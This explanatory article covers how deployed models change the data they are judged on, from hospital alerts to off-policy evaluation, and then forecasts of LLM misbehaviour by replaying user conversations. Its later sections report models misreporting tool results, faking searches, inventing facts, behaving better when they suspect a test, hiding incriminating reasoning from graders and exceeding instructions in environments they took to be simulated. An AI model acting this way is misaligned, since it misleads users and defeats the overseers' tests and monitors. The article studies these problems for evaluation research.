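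Calibration is no more reliable as a guide. Under the same conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes. Doctors either treat the same people as before or have changed treatment only where it has no effect. In the ward example, the rate among flagged patients would stay at 40% only if staff ignored the alert or the treatment did not work. In a real hospital, the rate could also stay at 40% because patients became sicker at the same time, which would hide a benefit.

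Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance drops to 0%. ECMO might have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would have no data to show it.

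### When the data depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of these effects. Ordinary testing assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues instead write *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model with parameters θ. If ℓ is the loss, a measure of error on one case *z*, the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

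$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\,\ell(z;\theta)\,]$$

The theory applies beyond medicine. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, uses the examples of video recommendations and traffic forecasts. If a site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. A chat assistant that suggests follow-up questions could have the same effect as the video site. Users click on the suggestions, and the logged clicks then look like evidence that users wanted to ask those questions.

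A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data from its own use would give back the same model. Suppose staff in the ward example treat a share of the flagged patients equal to the predicted risk *p*, so that a prediction of 40% leads them to treat 40%. Since treatment halves the risk, a stable prediction must satisfy:

$$p = 0.4\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{3}$$

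A model that predicts 33% would look perfectly calibrated for as long as staff used it, although 40% of these patients would deteriorate without it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with a heart-risk score. A patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it could have a stable score of 30%, which would prompt milder treatment than a 50% risk warrants.

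Some models never become stable. Suppose staff treat 80% of the group if the predicted risk is above 30%, and none of them otherwise. A prediction of 40% leads to an observed rate of 24%. The hospital retrains the model, which now predicts 24%, so the alerts stop and the rate returns to 40%. The next retraining brings the alerts back, and the cycle repeats. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a proof from the 1950s that at least one possible prediction will come true if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction. An alert threshold breaks that condition. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if small changes in the model cause only small enough changes in the data and the loss meets some conditions.

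A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show how this differs from stability with the example of a biased coin. Each case has a feature *x* that is either +1 or −1. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θ*x*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*x* + εθ*x*, where ε is the strength of the prediction's effect on the outcome. With squared error as the loss, the stable and optimal models are:

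$$\theta_{stable} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \theta_{optimal} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, the stable model predicts 64% when *x* is +1, and the event happens 64% of the time. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the event happens only 67.5% of the time, so the model is badly calibrated. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.225 compared with 0.230) because its more extreme predictions move the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning about the world as it is.

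Developers can check stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the new model does better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradict it. Optimality is harder to check because current data generally don't show how people would respond to a model that hasn't been deployed. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

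Neither property means that a model is good for the people it concerns, because the loss measures only prediction error. In the radiotherapy example, the harmful policy made survival easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) generalizes the problem by showing how to find models that actively shape outcomes while making predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It then asks whether such models are valuable.

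### Scoring only the untreated patients

To measure the alert's accuracy, evaluators need to know how many flagged patients would have deteriorated without it. The easiest approach is to look only at the flagged patients whom staff did not treat, of whom there are 200 in the ward example. If staff had skipped them at random, about 80 would deteriorate, which gives the correct 40%. But staff are more likely to skip patients who look well. If the 200 had an average risk of 15%, this method would give 15%, which is even further from the true 40% than 24% is.

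Inverse-probability weighting can correct this under the same two assumptions as for missing outcomes: the records contain the reasons for treatment, and every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. Feng and colleagues note that the more accurate the model is, the more likely the second assumption is to fail. If staff trust an alert enough to treat everyone with a very high score, there are no untreated patients with such scores to weight more heavily. This approach does not directly withhold care from any patient, but a wrong estimate could lead a hospital to drop a useful alert.

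### Withholding the alert at random

A hospital can avoid both assumptions by hiding the alert for a few randomly chosen patients. If it did this for 100 flagged patients, their deterioration rate would be an estimate of the 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{100}} \approx 0.096$$

Comparing this rate with the 24% among patients with alerts would also show how much the alert helps. The rate would measure the risk under usual care, not the risk without treatment, because staff would notice and treat some patients anyway. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart-disease prediction in New Zealand, makes the same distinction because many patients in its data started treatment during follow-up.

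The method assumes that staff don't apply what they learn from alerts to patients without alerts. A hospital could keep staff from doing so by assigning whole teams to work with or without them.

In the example, hiding 100 alerts would lead to 16 extra deteriorations. Ansari and colleagues object that once an alert is part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly give them fewer resources. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that in many settings it would be unethical *not* to withhold some scores. Hospitals have to update their models as conditions change, and retraining on treated patients makes the new model underestimate risk for everyone. Withholding scores from a small group, called a *holdout set*, limits the harm to that group.

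Researchers estimated the best size of a holdout set, the group of patients from whom a score is withheld, for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia. This is a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and doctors can lower the risk with aspirin. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a best size of 10,271 women, or about 2.6%, and another gave 13,313. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers lacked the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. Under their assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a larger programme can withhold the score from a smaller share of patients.

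This argument works for total harm, but the harm falls on the women without a score, and the benefit goes to women who are pregnant later. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout set can't be used where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. They consider it easier to justify for less serious conditions, such as tooth decay. It is also easier to justify before anyone knows whether an alert helps. Once a trial has shown a large benefit, withholding the alert does more harm, and ordinary accuracy figures are also most misleading.

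Random assignment can also show whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random before training a model, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome rates are α₀ and α₁ and their average is *m*, the estimated number of cases needed in each group simplifies to:

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{2m(1-m)}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}$$

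For rates of 40% and 24%, this formula gives about 65 patients per group. That is too few for a reliable test, because an average result would only just reach statistical significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. About 130 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. For rates of 40% and 38%, the same formula gives about 4,600 per group, still with only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect.

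Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the test on data from a Japanese online clothing shop that had placed recommended items on the page at random. They treated each item's position as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect in the men's section was so small that the test detected it in only about half of the samples of 100,000. They suggest that if an effect is too subtle to detect and experiments would be costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model. In a hospital, their method would be more burdensome than withholding alerts, because staff would also get alerts about patients who were in no danger.

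### Modelling the outcome without the alert

Ansari and colleagues try to correct the accuracy figures without withholding anything. Write *D* for deterioration, *A* for an alert, and *CE*(*M*) for the model's causal effect on the overall deterioration rate. The share of alerts that would have been right without treatment is:

$$P(D\mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

To estimate the model's effect, they multiply the share of patients treated by the average effect of treatment on them, before and after deployment, and subtract the first result from the second. Suppose nobody in the ward example got the treatment before the alert was introduced, and 8% of all patients get it now. If the treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, the model's effect is −0.20 × 0.08 = −0.016. Since 10% of patients have an alert, the corrected figure is 0.24 + 0.016/0.10 = 0.40, which is the right value for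 this example. Similar formulas correct sensitivity and specificity.

They tested the method on a million simulated patients, each assigned to one of 100 simulated clinicians, and varied how strongly the alert influenced treatment. They ran four scenarios, ranging from a completely new treatment to one that something else, such as a new blood test, was also promoting. When the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the observed share of correct alerts by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the truth in all four scenarios.

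The simulation was a favourable test, however. The method needs an accurate estimate of how well the treatment works, and estimates from real records can be wrong if doctors chose whom to treat using information that nobody wrote down. This problem could not arise in any of the four scenarios, because the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see. In the ward example, if a hospital thought the treatment lowered risk by 25 percentage points when the true reduction was 20, it would get a corrected figure of 44%.

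The method also assumes that the model affects treatment only through its alerts, though the lack of an alert might reassure staff. It works only for models that make a single yes-or-no prediction per patient or hospital stay, which excludes a score like the Epic Deterioration Index that updates every 15 minutes. As with scoring untreated patients, the ethical risk comes from acting on a wrong estimate.

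Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model as another input can make the problem worse. Doctors treat sicker patients more often, so an ordinary model may learn to associate treatment with high risk and predict a higher risk for patients just when treatment has lowered it. *Prediction under intervention* avoids this by using causal methods to estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. *From algorithms to action* explains that this requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, unless treatment was assigned at random. Randomised trials meet that condition, but most are too small to model many patient characteristics.

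### Measuring outcomes instead of accuracy

A hospital can also measure whether fewer patients die or need intensive care, instead of measuring accuracy. This is closer to what the hospital wants to know, and it would have revealed the harm in the radiotherapy example. But a simple before-and-after comparison is valid only if nothing else changed. Ansari and colleagues also point out that an accurate model may not reduce deaths if staff don't trust it or if they have no effective treatment to give.

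Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a *cluster-randomised trial* the best test. In such a trial, randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others do not. The trial doesn't need the assumption that nothing else changed, but all the patients of caregivers without access go without the model's help, and there may be many more of these patients than in a small holdout set. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

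*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses data from earlier randomised trials of models to bound the effect of a new one. It assumes that clinicians rely more on models that perform better, and that this reliance improves outcomes when a prediction is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. It also assumes that correct predictions cause no harm. That is plausible for a model that looks for a tumour on a scan, because the tumour is there whatever the model predicts. The assumption would be dangerous for the radiotherapy model, because some of its forecasts of early death came true as a result of the hospital acting on them.

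## Can recorded traffic stand in for a live test?

Most organisations have logs from an older system and can sometimes use them to estimate how a replacement would perform, without the delay and risk of a live trial. To do so, they need either enough past cases in which the old system did what the new one would do, or a way to recreate such cases.

### Reweighting past decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data logged under one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how another would perform. Suppose a software company's help page shows each visitor one of several articles, chosen partly at random, and then asks whether the problem is solved. The log has a result only for the article each visitor saw, and a new rule the company wants to test would often have picked a different one.

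*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) describes two basic solutions. In one, the *direct method*, analysts train a model to predict the result of each action, then average its predictions for the actions the new rule would choose. The predictions may be poor for the actions the new rule prefers if the old rule rarely chose them.

The other solution is *inverse-propensity weighting*, which applies the weighting used for missing labels to the cases in which the old rule happened to do what the new one would do. In the notation of *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016), μ(*a*|*x*) is the probability that the old rule chose action *a* in a case with features *x*, π(*a*|*x*) is the probability that the new rule would choose it, and *r* is the result:

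$$\hat{V}_{IPS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

For each kind of case, the old system must have had some chance of taking any action the new rule might choose. A hospital alert with a fixed threshold doesn't meet this requirement. If the alert has always gone off at scores above 40, the log contains no patient who scored 45 without triggering an alert, so it can't show what would happen if the hospital raised the threshold to 50. Someone has to build randomness into the old system beforehand and record the probability of each action. Even then, the estimate can be wrong if future cases differ from past ones.

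Even when the requirement is met, the estimate can be imprecise. Suppose the help page's log covers 10,000 visits, the old rule showed a certain article 10% of the time at random, and the article solves the problem for 5% of the people who see it. The company wants to know what would happen if it always showed that article. About 1,000 of the logged visitors saw it, and it helped about 50 of them. Each of these successes counts ten times:

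$$\frac{50\times 10}{10{,}000} = 5\%$$

The method is unbiased, which means that its estimates would average 5% over many such logs. But a single estimate has a larger standard error (typical chance error) than a live test in which 10,000 visitors all see the article:

$$SE_{log} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05/0.1 - 0.05^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.7\text{ points} \qquad SE_{live} = \sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.2\text{ points}$$

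The 95% margin of error is therefore about ±1.4 percentage points with the log and ±0.4 with the live test. To match the live test's precision, the company would need about 105,000 logged visits. If the old rule had shown the article only 1% of the time, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the company could hardly tell a 5% success rate from an 8% one.

### Combining weights with predictions

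Dudík and colleagues recommend a *doubly robust* estimator, which combines the two solutions. It starts from the direct method's prediction for every case, then uses the logged results to correct that prediction. For a new rule that always chooses action π(*x*) in a case with features *x*, the formula is:

$$\hat{V}_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{\rho}(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{\hat{\mu}(a_i\mid x_i)}\,\bigl(r_i-\hat{\rho}(x_i,a_i)\bigr)\right]$$

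Here ρ̂ is the predicted result, μ̂ is the analyst's estimate of the old rule's probability, and the indicator **1** is 1 if the two rules agree on the case and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the company makes two mistakes. Its prediction model expects the article to help 7% of visitors instead of 5%, and its records give the article's chance of appearing as 12.5% when it was really 10%. The direct method would give 7%, and inverse-propensity weighting would give 4%. The doubly robust estimate would be 5.4% on average, because its bias is the product of the two errors:

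$$\underbrace{(0.07-0.05)}_{\text{prediction error}}\times\underbrace{\left(1-\frac{0.10}{0.125}\right)}_{\text{probability error}} = 0.02\times 0.2 = 0.004$$

If either error were zero, the bias would be zero too, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

The doubly robust method can also reduce the standard error, but not by much in the original example. Even with perfect predictions, it would only fall from 0.71 to 0.69 points, because only 1,000 visitors saw the article. The benefit is much larger for an article that helps 95% of visitors, where the standard error is 2.9 points with inverse-propensity weighting and 0.69 with the doubly robust method and accurate predictions. The inverse-propensity estimate is less precise because it depends on how often the old rule happened to show the article. If the rule showed it 1,060 times instead of the expected 1,000, the estimated success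 rate would be about 101%.

Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public datasets in which the correct category for every item was known. For each item, they picked one category at random, as if an old rule had chosen it, and revealed only whether it was right. They then estimated a classifier's error rate from this partial information, 500 times per dataset. The direct method was much more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust method had less variance than inverse-propensity weighting. The test favoured both weighted methods because the researchers knew the exact probability of every choice, which real logs may not record.

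*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) extends the approach to rules that change as they learn from earlier cases. Allowing a small, controllable bias lets the extended method make better use of the data.

Weighting becomes impractical when a system makes many choices in a row. If a treatment plan involves five decisions and the old rule made each required choice 10% of the time, only one patient in 100,000 would have followed the whole plan. A chat assistant's reply consists of hundreds of choices, one for each word or part of a word. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to pick each of the 100 words in a logged reply, the weight on that reply would be 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A few such replies would determine the whole estimate.

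Unlike a hospital working with last year's patients, a chat assistant's developers can take a recorded conversation, have the new model write the next reply, and grade that reply. But they still don't know how the user would have responded.

### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps.

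1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the *prefix*, and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and freeze the grading instructions for every kind on it. The share of simulated replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour.
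5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

They tried this on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing the output of a tool. They did the grading by prompting GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

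The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and use through the developer service. The forecasts may not hold for those kinds of use.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, while those for GPT-5.4 were prospective. The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the model came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day.

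### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model.

The first test was whether each method could tell if a behaviour would become more or less common. The Challenging Prompts cover nine of the 20 behaviours. Over three releases, the live rates of these nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

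Three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts were ties on extremist content, where the test had recorded no failures by either the old or the new model. Without these three cases, the simulation would score nine out of ten and the Challenging Prompts seven out of ten. The ties still count against the test, since it failed to detect real changes, but they exaggerate the difference for behaviours the test can measure. Also, a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

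The simulation also forecasts how often behaviours will occur in live use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or about 7. The correlation between forecast and live rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but even rough forecasts would correlate strongly because some of these behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others.

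A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average (*p* = 0.66). These six behaviours show how mixed the results were. The figures are flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in live use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
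| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase that a forecast based on past rates would have missed. But it also predicted a large fall in invented facts, which instead became slightly more common. The planned statistical test penalised each forecast according to how improbable it made the observed counts, so common behaviours had a large influence on the result. The simulation's gain on tool results and its loss on invented facts almost cancelled out.

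The simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change assumption on eight of the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true change is small.

The overall comparison changed several times as the team revised its work. The forecasts registered in March did slightly worse on average than assuming no change, and the revised April forecasts did slightly better, though neither difference was statistically significant. The team then found that someone had miscopied the previous rate for invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of about 268. Correcting this put the no-change assumption slightly ahead again. The final comparison with the Challenging Prompts favoured the simulation (*p* = 0.047), but it also depended on a correction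 the team made after seeing the results, so Williams and colleagues don't consider it confirmatory.

### The error on calculator hacking

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on *calculator hacking*, where a model does arithmetic in its web browser tool but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 replies per 100,000, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. That gap is probably too large to be sampling error. If the researchers replayed all their roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 should have produced about 70 cases, but the forecast corresponds to about three.

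Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of that model's simulated replies would have found it before release. This evidence is limited because the researchers ran the audit afterwards, on one fairly common behaviour they already knew about. For GPT-5.4, an audit of live conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team calculated that this audit should have detected any that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, provided it never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

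To find out why forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues used a comparison much like the one Ötles and colleagues used for the Michigan infection model. Write *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and *r*<sub>live</sub> for GPT-5.4's rate in real use. After the release, the researchers could also have GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own conversations. On a logarithmic scale, the error then splits in two:

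$$\log\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r_{live}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{changed traffic}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r_{live}}}_{\text{replay environment}}$$

The first part compares the same model on two sets of conversations, and the second compares replayed and live replies on the same kind of traffic. The replay environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. Without the errors it introduced, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated replies with different software from the live product, and they have since fixed this.

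This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask next month. But the result comes from similar chat models released within about seven months of each other. If a product launch brought in new kinds of users, changes in traffic could cause a much larger share of the error.

Traffic can also change between releases. For the median behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during these periods, so users may not have caused all the weekly variation. Still, the results suggest using prefixes from the most recent weeks. Williams and colleagues had sampled from a longer period for their forecasts, hoping to cover more kinds of use.

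### Simulating the tools that an agent uses

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model does more than write text. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests to other computers hundreds of times in one task. By the time researchers replay the task, those files and services will have changed. Researchers also can't safely give an unreleased model access to the live systems, because it might cause the damage they are trying to predict.

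OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tools. When the candidate model issues a command, the simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its employees. The simulator had the original session, so it could return the same result for the same command. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

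They then showed a model based on GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own earlier tasks in this environment, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality.

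The second result is the stronger evidence. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the tool simulator, so it may have missed the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. A simulated response can also look realistic but be wrong, for example if a test passes in the simulation but would have failed on a real computer. The original session is less helpful the more the new model's approach differs from the old one's. The tasks came only from sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and those may be easier to simulate than the rest.

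OpenAI has since used the method on a much more capable model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't access a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with the public WildChat collection. They picked 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had each new model rewrite the last reply.

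Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given way 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such forecasts are useful for telling common problems from rare ones, but they would often fail to identify the safer of two similar models.

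Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain some of WildChat's weaknesses in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Forecasts were worst for six behaviours that the researchers associate with agents, such as misreporting a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. A few very bad forecasts probably account for much of that difference, since the average error across all forms of misalignment was only a factor of 3.6.

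Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misalignment rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The forecasts got much worse for one behaviour, hiding uncertainty from the user. The grader may need to read the reasoning to find doubts that a confident-sounding answer leaves out.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misalignment in invented scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This may be because ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model will behave when the stakes are high, or because Petri's overall score depends largely on common faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll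 don't know which. They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models, although the replies weren't labelled by model. They had no live misbehaviour rates for the other companies' models to check the results against.

### When a model recognises the test

Replayed conversations are also less likely to look like tests than prompts that people write for an evaluation. Many current models can detect that a written test is a test, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, and any sign of evaluation in their input may change how they reply.

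Williams and colleagues measured this ability in GPT-5.2. They gave transcripts of its work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, which included public and private tests of coding, mathematics and alignment. Most of the test transcripts seem to have been recognisable from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The mislabelled real conversations were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

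Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it during the test, so the researchers also looked at the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while working. The model stated that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in the other, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned more broadly about how someone might grade or monitor it, which researchers call *metagaming*, in 62% and 76% of test cases respectively, compared with 0.12% in real use.

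This can make an offline result badly wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it takes the situation to be real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 99% of test cases and 5% of real ones:

$$\text{test: } 0.99\times 0.1\% + 0.01\times 1\% \approx 0.11\% \qquad \text{live: } 0.05\times 0.1\% + 0.95\times 1\% \approx 0.96\%$$

The test would underestimate the live rate by a factor of almost nine. A larger test of the same kind would give a more precise estimate with the same bias. Comparisons between models could also be misleading, because a new model might score better by recognising more of the tests.

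*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations to some extent. Training meant to make a model safer can also strengthen the effect. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that some alignment training on OpenAI's o3 model at least doubled its evaluation awareness.

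Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem. The detector labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, about the same as for real ones. The simulation was also close to real use on the two measures of reasoning. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations here, and a different model might detect that it did not write the earlier replies.

The results for GPT-6 Astra show why realism matters. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, compares two kinds of test. In one that imitated the conditions of an earlier security incident, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for Astra. In more realistic work settings, it fell by only a factor of two or three, closer to the halving in OpenAI's simulation. Evaluation awareness could explain the difference, but so could training aimed at the kind of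 failure that caused the incident. OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show about other settings.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. According to the news site Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra often considers whether its environment is simulated. The institute also noted that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions in real incidents. Evaluators therefore can't adjust test scores by a fixed amount on the assumption that live behaviour will be worse.

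### What the user would have said next

A deployment simulation stops after one reply, because the recorded conversation can't show how the user would have answered the new model. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues continued the simulation for several turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. That may be true for the behaviours they tracked, most of which a grader can see in a single reply, but it is less likely to be true for problems that build up over a conversation. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 might have encouraged a user's bad plan a little more with each answer. A one-reply simulation would show the first flattering reply to a recorded message, but not the more extreme message the user might have sent in response.

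The replies in the earlier part of each conversation also come from the old model. If that model was cautious, people may have given up on certain requests before the point where the simulation begins. With a more helpful model, they might have continued and made a request that it should refuse. This is a performative effect, since the model's replies shape the messages it later receives.

New uses are even harder to anticipate. If a company adds a tool that lets its assistant send email, none of the recorded conversations will include a user asking it to do so. Williams and colleagues also list world events, seasonal changes and new privacy rules as reasons future conversations may differ from recorded ones.

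### Grader errors that the comparison can't reveal

Graders make mistakes, and for rare behaviours even a tiny share of false alarms can dominate the results. Suppose a model produces extremist content in 5 out of 100,000 replies. The grader catches 80% of these, but it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other replies. The measured rate is then:

$$0.8\times 5 + 0.0001\times 99{,}995 \approx 14 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

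The check after release would not reveal this, because the same grader scores both the simulated and the live replies. It could give 14 both times, and the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate was 5. Agreement between the two figures shows that the simulation predicts the grader's live score. Checking whether the grader is right requires human review or another independent measure.

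Comparisons between models are also unreliable if a grader is better at catching misbehaviour in one model than in another. Williams and colleagues let their graders read a model's reasoning, which often reveals an intention to deceive that the reply hides. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. If the graders in the Astra simulation also relied on its reasoning, some of the drop in flags could have come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect. OpenAI's other alignment tests also showed improvement, but some of them were affected by evaluation awareness.

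### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

The simulation can't measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI, and some serious harms are much rarer than that. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of a million is:

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%$$

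If a failure occurred in one of every 10 million conversations, developers who replayed one million recorded conversations would miss it about nine times out of ten. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week. The developers would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

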